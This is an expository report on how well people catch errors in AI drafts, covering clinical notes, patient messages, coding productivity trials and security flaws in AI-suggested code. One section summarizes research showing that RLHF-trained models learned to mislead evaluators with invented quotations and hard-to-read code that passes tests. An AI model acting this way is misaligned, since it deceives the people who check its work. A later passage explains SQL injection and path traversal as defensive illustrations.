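The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misreported or misattributed something that was said. Some drafts had more than one of these faults. These figures cover only the errors the physicians noticed, and a survey form had asked them whether the draft left out anything they would have written themselves. Doctors don't ordinarily get that prompt when they sign notes, so they probably notice fewer omissions.

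Omissions were more common than inventions but less often dangerous. The physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions a serious risk if left uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. O'Kane and colleagues report a similar pattern from other research, in which 44% of invented sentences and 16.7% of omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### Errors in emergency discharge notes

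*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors in AI drafts with what physicians leave out when they write notes themselves. At a hospital in Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they did the same cases again by editing drafts from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's records.

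An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. This is encouraging, but it concerns a single error. The physicians had also already written a note on the same patient by hand, so they knew the case better than someone seeing it for the first time.

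Song and colleagues compared the six omissions with what physicians had written without AI. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety. It also means an omission in a draft often leaves the finished note no worse than it would have been without AI. But in the other 15 notes the physician had included the item, and a physician who trusted the draft might have left it out. The audit checked the edited notes for the invention but not for the omissions, so we don't know how often physicians put the missing items back.

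Other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each was made. On a five-point scale, the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness and the handwritten notes 4.03. Editing the drafts lowered their completeness to 4.23 and their correctness from 4.45 to 4.38, but raised their conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23. The physicians who edited the drafts seem to have spent most of that time shortening them, which can remove made-up details but doesn't fill in missing ones.

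The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Some of that saving must come from familiarity, because the handwritten notes always came first.

A stronger model does not necessarily omit less. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which found invented information in 2 summaries and omissions in 25. Song's much smaller model invented information in 2% of its drafts and omitted information in 12%. The two studies covered different documents, and auditors may disagree about what a summary should contain, so the higher omission rate isn't evidence that omissions are increasing.

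### What clinicians change in visit notes

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes written by 73 clinicians at a California medical center between September 2024 and August 2025. They divided the changes into 713 edits, many involving more than one kind of content.

| Content changed | Share of edits |
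|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |

Changes to wording and style were much rarer. Many of the edits corrected something that would look wrong to a clinician. For example, an entry for the epilepsy drug Keppra read "Keppra one pump" twice a day, and was changed to "Keppra 500 mg". Other edits made a claim less certain, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to". About 31% of the word-level changes were insertions, and specialists often added details that a general draft lacked, such as which finger was affected. So people do fill gaps, at least where their specialty has a customary list of things to record.

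These edits show what clinicians noticed and chose to change. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they sampled only notes that someone had edited. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. The physicians who assessed drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them, so leaving a note untouched was not necessarily careless.

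There are few measurements of how long this editing takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that published studies of these tools in use measure time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

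Biro and colleagues (2025) measured this directly for another kind of draft, replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary-care physicians to review 18 AI-written replies in a simulation. Four replies contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
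- no recognition that the patient's symptoms suggested a blood clot and needed urgent care
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each received four drafts containing an error. On average, they missed the error in two-thirds of these drafts, so about 53 of the 80 faulty replies went out with the error still in them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

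Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians per reply must have edited the text and still left the error in, which makes editing poor evidence that someone has checked a draft.

Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the diabetic emergency. The average implies that about 13 missed each of the other errors, so they overlooked the misspelling, which was visible on the page, nearly as often as the missing warnings. People who skim can miss even visible errors. With so few physicians and only one example of each error, the study can't rank the errors by how hard they are to notice.

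The study also can't show that the drafts did harm, because every physician had them. A busy doctor answering without a draft might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus too. The outdated vaccine advice seems less likely to have appeared without a draft, because a doctor would have had to remember and type it.

The time saved on such messages is small. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions, included irrelevant or inaccurate details, and often created more editing work than they saved. The Dartmouth team judged drafts by their similarity to what physicians would write, so NYU's recorded times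 are better evidence about speed. If physicians save those 20 seconds by skimming the drafts, though, the figure overstates the benefit.

### Why fluent mistakes are harder to catch

People who don't understand a subject tend to write about it vaguely or clumsily, so readers of human writing can often treat a bad sentence as a reason to check the claim in it. Language models write equally smooth sentences whether the content is right or wrong, so readers lose that clue. Smoothness may also make a claim more believable, since psychologists have found that people are more inclined to judge a statement true when it is easy to read.

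Older speech recognition errors often produced nonsense. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in such transcripts from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some errors by current systems read well. In a test of ten systems on dictated orthodontic records, one system changed an instruction to wear a device for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

Training can make this worse. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound convincing, this process rewards the model for giving such answers.

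*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without anyone intending it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The study compared the evaluators' judgments of each model before and after RLHF.

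| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after | Rise in acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

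After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first reading test, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and their judgments overall were less accurate than random guessing.

The trained reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the model's faulty programs now passed them. This suggests more generally that, even without persuasion, if developers train a model until it passes a check, the remaining errors will mostly be ones the check can't detect.

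The models were small and built on systems from 2023, and the three-minute limit was too short for reading the whole passage carefully. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about a doctor or analyst using a current model without a strict time limit. Later studies have mostly looked at how people respond to wrong answers, without comparing a model before and after training. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation made people rely more on the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

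People still miss plausible errors when they work with a modern coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to do with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

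They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that gap is the time spent on the repair, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough. The success rate also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### Invented facts from an organization's chatbot

The doctors and programmers could compare the draft with a conversation or a list of requirements, but a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds usually has nothing to compare the answer with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

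In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies relevant to AI advisors that companies, hospitals and other bodies offer under their own names. They distinguish three things that researchers often confuse: *skepticism* (realizing that an answer might need checking), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). A person can be skeptical without checking, or check and still miss the error. In one of the studies, researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers, and some users accepted it even after hesitating.

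Nearly all 18 studies measured reliance, but the review classified only two as examining skepticism and six as examining verification. So when people act on an invented fact, we seldom know whether they never doubted it or doubted it and failed to find the error. The remedy depends on which happened, since people who never doubted the fact need a reason to check it and those who missed the error need an easier way to check.

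Blanchard and colleagues suggest that readers may doubt an answer because it contradicts something they know or because of the type of content it contains. A reader who has learned that AI systems often invent citations may check every citation, including those that look normal. Doubt based on the type of content matters most for inventions that fit their context, because nothing in the text makes them look suspicious. But none of the studies varied the type of content, so it is still unknown whether people become more careful with riskier types. Court records are discouraging, since a public database had listed 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI by May 2026. Many of these inventions were presumably nonexistent precedents that a lawyer could have looked up in minutes.

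Few studies have examined organizations' own chatbots in real use. Most of the 18 studies used quizzes, simulated advice or similar tasks. An official logo might make people trust an answer more, but Blanchard and colleagues found too little evidence to say.

### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

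*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was present, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

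One theory is that people also miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another possible cause is mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) call the main one in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time.

The effect also occurs outside simple visual searches. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling data missed a larger share of the positive items as these became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half when 10% of items were positive. Combining several people's answers didn't help in that case, because most of them made the same mistake.

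If checking a draft works the same way, people will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, but the number they miss may not rise. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed about 3.5 targets per 100 images when half the images had one (50 × 7%), and 0.3 when 1% did (1 × 30%). The miss rate rose fourfold, but targets were 50 times rarer, so the number missed fell by more than 90%. Lijo's search model, in which a calibrated person checks less as the AI improves, predicts that the number of missed errors won't fall until checking stops being worthwhile. Wolfe's result is more encouraging, but the participants had less to gain from stopping early than someone with a long report to read.

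The effect may be weaker with drafts. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and in some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, it appeared only with that feedback. People who check drafts rarely get any. A doctor, for example, isn't told that the last 20 notes had no errors. On the other hand, expecting fewer errors could do more damage with drafts because the search is more open-ended. A person searching a suitcase for a weapon knows what weapons look like, but an error in a draft can take almost any form, including an omission.

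Experiments on drafts offer only hints about whether people miss errors because most of what they see is correct. Physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in a study by Biro and colleagues, who suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than in most low-prevalence experiments, so rarity can't be the main explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is consistent with people relaxing quickly after a success, but the 11 tasks came from six people, and programmers who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who had not.

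A proper test would give people the same kinds of errors at different rates, such as one draft in two, one in ten and one in a hundred. It would be expensive, because at the lowest rate participants would have to check 3,000 drafts to see 30 errors. Until someone runs it, it is safest to assume that a more accurate AI will leave fewer errors in finished work, but that a person checking its drafts will be more likely to miss any given error.

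## Whether imperfect code saves programmers time

Programmers have an advantage over a doctor checking a draft note, because they can run a draft to see whether it works. A crash reveals a defect at once, but code that runs can still do the wrong thing, and finding that out may take as long as writing the code. Before AI chatbots became common, several research teams knowingly gave programmers faulty code and measured whether it helped.

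### A faulty translation instead of an empty file

In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) had 32 IBM engineers translate code from one programming language, Java, into another, Python. Each engineer spent 30 minutes working alone on one piece of code and 30 minutes on another with translations from an AI model called TransCoder. The translations averaged 0.37 errors per line, and only 47% of their methods (the separate functions that make up a piece of code) worked.

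The engineers still wrote better code with the translations than alone, with 0.31 errors per line instead of 0.63 and 50.9% of methods working instead of 31.4%. Most of the improvement came from the translations themselves, since submitting one unread would have gotten about 47% of the methods right. Seventeen of the 32 engineers had a lower error rate than the best translation they received, but nine had a higher rate than the worst one. Many never ran their code, though running it would have exposed many of the errors.

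Engineers left out far less code and documentation with AI than when working alone, but the total number of mistranslated statements rose from about 110 to 280, probably in part because they submitted more code.

The AI didn't make the work feel much easier. Engineers rated their effort at 10.9 out of 20 with the AI's translations and 12.1 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers with the translations were reviewing code instead of writing it, which one compared to "fixing legacy buggy code". Those who received five translations instead of one found the task more frustrating and mentally demanding, and their code was no better.

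The study couldn't measure time saved, because everyone had 30 minutes and nobody was expected to finish. The engineers got more methods right in the same time, which suggests they would have reached a half-working version sooner. But finding the last few errors in someone else's code might have taken up the time they saved.

Two engineers gave up early when working alone because they didn't know the languages well enough, and Weisz and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Both improved on the AI's code when they had it, so the comparison probably understates how much a poor translation helps people who would otherwise be stuck.

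### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A *patch* is a small change to a program, usually to fix a bug. Some automatic repair tools generate many patches and keep those that pass the program's tests. Tests cover only some possible inputs, so many wrong patches pass.

For *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues asked 12 doctoral students at MIT to fix two bugs in programs they didn't know. All the students knew which line was faulty. Half also received five patches for each bug, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. The two groups submitted about the same number of correct fixes and took about the same time.

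The students with patches submitted 12 fixes. Seven were supplied patches that they hadn't changed, and most of the patches they chose were wrong, although the instructions had repeatedly warned them that a patch could pass the tests and still be incorrect. They spent only 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. For one bug, the correct patch removed a whole check from the code, but the students spent about 3% of their time on patches that made such large changes. The study had too few people to rule out a moderate benefit, but it shows how people can overlook a correct answer they've been given.

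In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2020), 30 computer science students had half an hour to fix each of four bugs. For each bug, ten students worked by hand and another ten had patches from a collection of repair tools.

| Bug | Patches supplied | Correct patches | What the patches were like | Fixed by hand | Fixed with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
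| 1 | 26 | 3 | Nearly all changed the faulty code | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 48 | 1 | Changed many different places | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | Contained part of the right fix | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | Meaningless code | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

More students fixed the third bug with the patches than without them, even though none of the patches was correct. Fewer students fixed the second bug with the patches than without them. One of those patches was correct, but students had to find it among 47 wrong ones. With ten students in each group, chance could explain the differences on these two bugs, but it is a less likely explanation for the differences on the first and fourth.

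Liang and colleagues conclude that wrong patches help when they point to the right place and do harm when they are both numerous and poor. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and four bugs are too few to separate the effect of the number of patches from that of their quality. A third group of students provides some further support. These students used a tool that removed wrong patches by asking questions about the bug, and nine out of ten fixed the fourth bug, so most of the harm disappeared once students could get rid of the meaningless patches.

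### Why flawed code helped in some experiments and not others

Flawed code helped most when people had little to start from. Without it, the IBM engineers would have started from an empty file, and the students who tried to fix Liang's first bug by hand had to find the fault themselves. A wrong patch is most useful for showing where the fault is, which didn't help the MIT students because they already knew the faulty line.

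To save time, partly right code must also complete some of the work. If half the methods in a code translation work, the engineer has only the other half to fix. But a one-line patch that makes the wrong change leaves almost the whole problem unsolved, so fixing it takes nearly as long as writing the patch from scratch.

Checking was also easier for the engineers at IBM, who could compare the Python with the Java line by line. The MIT students had no correct version to compare with, and all five patches had passed the tests. To tell the patches apart, they had to understand the bug well enough to fix it themselves.

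An earlier experiment by Tao and colleagues, which both patch studies discuss, fits this account. Programmers received a single patch, and the better patches were correct for three of the five bugs. Those given the better patches produced more correct fixes than programmers who knew only which method contained the bug. Those given low-quality patches did worse.

### Experienced developers with AI tools from early 2025

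The experiments so far gave people unfamiliar code and little time. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that researches what AI systems can do, studied the opposite case in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

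The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

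Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The times include changes the developers made after others reviewed their code.

Earlier trials found that AI saved programmers a lot of time. In one by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI took 56% less time to write a simple web server, and a trial inside a company found a 21% speedup. Both trials used set exercises that required little knowledge of existing code. Other studies counted the lines or changes developers produced in their normal jobs, but AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI could be used on it.

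### Where the extra time went

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes AI generated in Cursor. After rejecting one, they either tried a different prompt or gave up and did the work themselves. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again without it. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line.

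A 44% acceptance rate can still save time. In the formula for office tasks, GPT-5's drafts saved time at 39%, because reviewing a draft took about a quarter as long as doing the task. But programmers who know a project well can often make a change quickly, so the AI can save them less time and must be right more often to be worth trying.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting, though this estimate is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks. Even if the AI saved no coding time, these 16 minutes would not account for all 19 extra minutes. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and their screens showed no activity for a somewhat larger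 share of the time than without AI.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well and could do without looking anything up. They said the AI was useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Others complained that the AI lacked unwritten information about the project, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. It also did worse in large files and sometimes edited unrelated parts of them.

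Becker and colleagues think that this familiarity, the size of the projects, the unwritten knowledge and the AI's unreliability all contributed to the slowdown, but they warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly. They found less support for the idea that the developers slowed down because they were new to the tool. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

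The developers might also have used AI to do more on each task. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected a task to take, but that difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't always more useful. Developers who thought they had expanded their tasks slowed down less than those who didn't, so doing more on each task is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

### How badly programmers judged their own speed

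Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, so many hours of experience had barely changed their view. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, which put their final estimate off by 39 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

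The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could compare one finished task with another, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

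This misjudgment probably made the slowdown worse. Even on tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could choose not to use it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. For this reason, Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes.

Other programmers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites studies of early code-completion tools that found modest or no measurable effects, although developers thought well of the tools. Weisz's engineers also said that AI made them faster, but their time was fixed at 30 minutes, so nobody could check whether it did.

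Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence about time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking mainly how much more value they created with AI. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, and that METR's own research staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest figures. Even when people judge both correctly, value and speed can rise by different amounts. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that they would never have built by hand. Counting all the hours it would have taken by hand as time saved would exaggerate the benefit, because the dashboard may not have been worth those hours.

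### Why the same trial supports different numbers

Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown from the trial's public data, then got 24% by comparing total hours, which gives long tasks more weight. The 19% figure is an average of proportional changes, in which every task counts equally.

The average proportional change in task time can differ from the change in total time. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI, but with it one takes half an hour and the other two hours. In proportional terms, halving one time and doubling the other cancel out, so the average effect is zero. But the total rises from two hours to two and a half, an increase of 25%. In the trial, times varied more with AI than without it, and Lijo shows that this extra spread is enough to explain nearly all of the gap between 19% and 24%.

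Developers deciding whether AI usually slows them down may care more about the 19% figure, while an employer paying by the hour would want the 24% figure. The tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat longer, and both figures adjust for this. Without that adjustment, total hours were 34% higher with AI.

The result is also less certain than 246 tasks might suggest, because only 16 developers did them and one person's tasks tend to have similar results. Lijo uses a method designed for small groups and gets an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI didn't save these developers the 24% they expected, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Lijo estimates that reliably detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks.

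The average also doesn't determine how often AI helped. Suppose two tasks took two and four hours without AI, and two similar tasks took three and five hours with it. Without AI, the three-hour task might have taken two hours and the five-hour task four, in which case AI helped on neither. Or the three-hour task might have taken four hours and the five-hour task two, in which case AI helped on one. The recorded times would be the same either way, which is why, as mentioned earlier, AI may have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of METR's tasks. A developer who remembers AI saving hours on a particular task could well be right.

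### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The first results appeared in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits completed more than 800 tasks, with AI use again randomly allowed or forbidden.

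| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) reports the later results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. Lijo's calculation using total hours gives a larger saving of 25% for the returning developers.

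METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing developers and tasks that would have shown larger savings. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

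As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 4% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 4%, although the saving across all ten is about 18%. METR believes the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit how far off the results could be.

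Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If they abandoned the tasks that were going slowly, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers who used agents found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while the agent was running.

METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Better tools are the most obvious reason why AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, although practice and a different selection of tasks may have contributed. New recruits saved less time, which is surprising because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where the first trial would suggest that AI helps more. However, the two groups' intervals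 overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

### Newer models and whole changes written by agents

METR has since tried a design that depends less on people's willingness to work without AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, everyone had to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

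Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working without it. But if switching models can save that much time, even on one kind of task, the 19% slowdown with models from early 2025 is a poor guide to what developers should expect now.

An agent can write a complete *pull request*, a proposed change that other people review before it becomes part of the project, rather than just suggest a few lines. In early tests on some of the projects in METR's first trial, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer would still have had to finish the work.

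*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a paper on how projects set up their agents, describes research on more recent use. In one study, open-source maintainers accepted 84% of the pull requests that agents wrote. In another, development sped up considerably in projects where an agent was the first AI tool, but hardly at all where developers already had AI in their code editors. An agent may therefore save a lot of time compared with working by hand, but little compared with the AI tools a team already uses.

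Studies also disagree because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically used only five. It concludes that AI can help programmers but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

METR's trials count only the time of the developer who does the task, not the time of the people who review the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines the output of whole companies, using records of code, tasks and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Both assistants and agents led programmers to produce more code, but the amount of finished software didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote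 more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Some of the time that agents saved programmers therefore became extra work for the colleagues who had to check their code.

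## Bugs and security flaws that code assistants leave in finished software

In the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers asked for more revisions after programmers began using agents, but reviewers can only ask for fixes to faults they notice. Security flaws are easy to miss because a program that has one usually works as expected until someone attacks it. Some researchers count the flaws in code that an AI writes by itself. Others count the flaws in code that people hand over after working with an AI, and only these counts can show whether an assistant leaves more defects in finished software.

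### Flaws in what the AI writes

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) and is for code that nobody had edited. Pearce and colleagues had GitHub's assistant Copilot complete programs in 89 scenarios based on the most dangerous entries in a standard catalog of software weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%.

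These rates don't apply to everyday code, because Pearce chose the scenarios for their risk. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on general programming exercises in which only about 2% of Copilot's answers contained certain weaknesses.

The 40% figure also comes without a comparable rate for human programmers. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave Copilot prompts based on vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of the cases. The study included only places where a person had already made a mistake, so it doesn't show that Copilot is safer than people.

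### A database query built by joining strings

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people several security-related programming tasks. One was to write a JavaScript function that takes a student's name and age and adds them to a database table. The assistant often suggested code that joined pieces of text to make the database command, along these lines:

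`"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"`

If the name is Ana and the age is 20, the command ends with `VALUES ('Ana', 20)` and the database adds the right row. A programmer who tries one or two names like this will conclude that the function works.

The flaw is that the database can't distinguish the parts of the command the programmer wrote from the parts that came from a user. It treats the apostrophes as the start and end of the name, so a name containing an apostrophe ends too early. Suppose someone types `Ana', 99) -- ` into the name field. The command now ends with `VALUES ('Ana', 99) -- ', 20)`. The two hyphens make the database ignore everything after them, so it stores an age of 99 instead of 20. On some systems, an attacker could use the same trick to add a second command that deletes the table. This attack is called *SQL injection*, after the language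 the commands are written in.

Testing the function with the name O'Brien would expose the flaw, because the database would read the name as "O" and report an error at "Brien". A reviewer could find it without running the code by looking for queries that contain a plus sign. The usual fix is to write `VALUES (?, ?)` and send the name and age separately, so the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain.

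In Perry's experiment, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection. The paper's text gives 7% for people without it, but its breakdown of the answers shows 21% (3 of 14). If 21% is right, chance could easily explain the difference.

### Two early experiments with different results

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without AI. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web.

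| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. When Perry and colleagues combined all five and adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of harm on some tasks, particularly encryption, but weaker evidence of harm in general.

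On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people whose answers were insecure trusted it more than people whose answers were secure. On the folder task, one participant asked the assistant to refuse files outside a folder called "/safedir" and accepted code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The check looks right, but it would allow "/safedir/../passwords", where the two dots lead back out of the folder.

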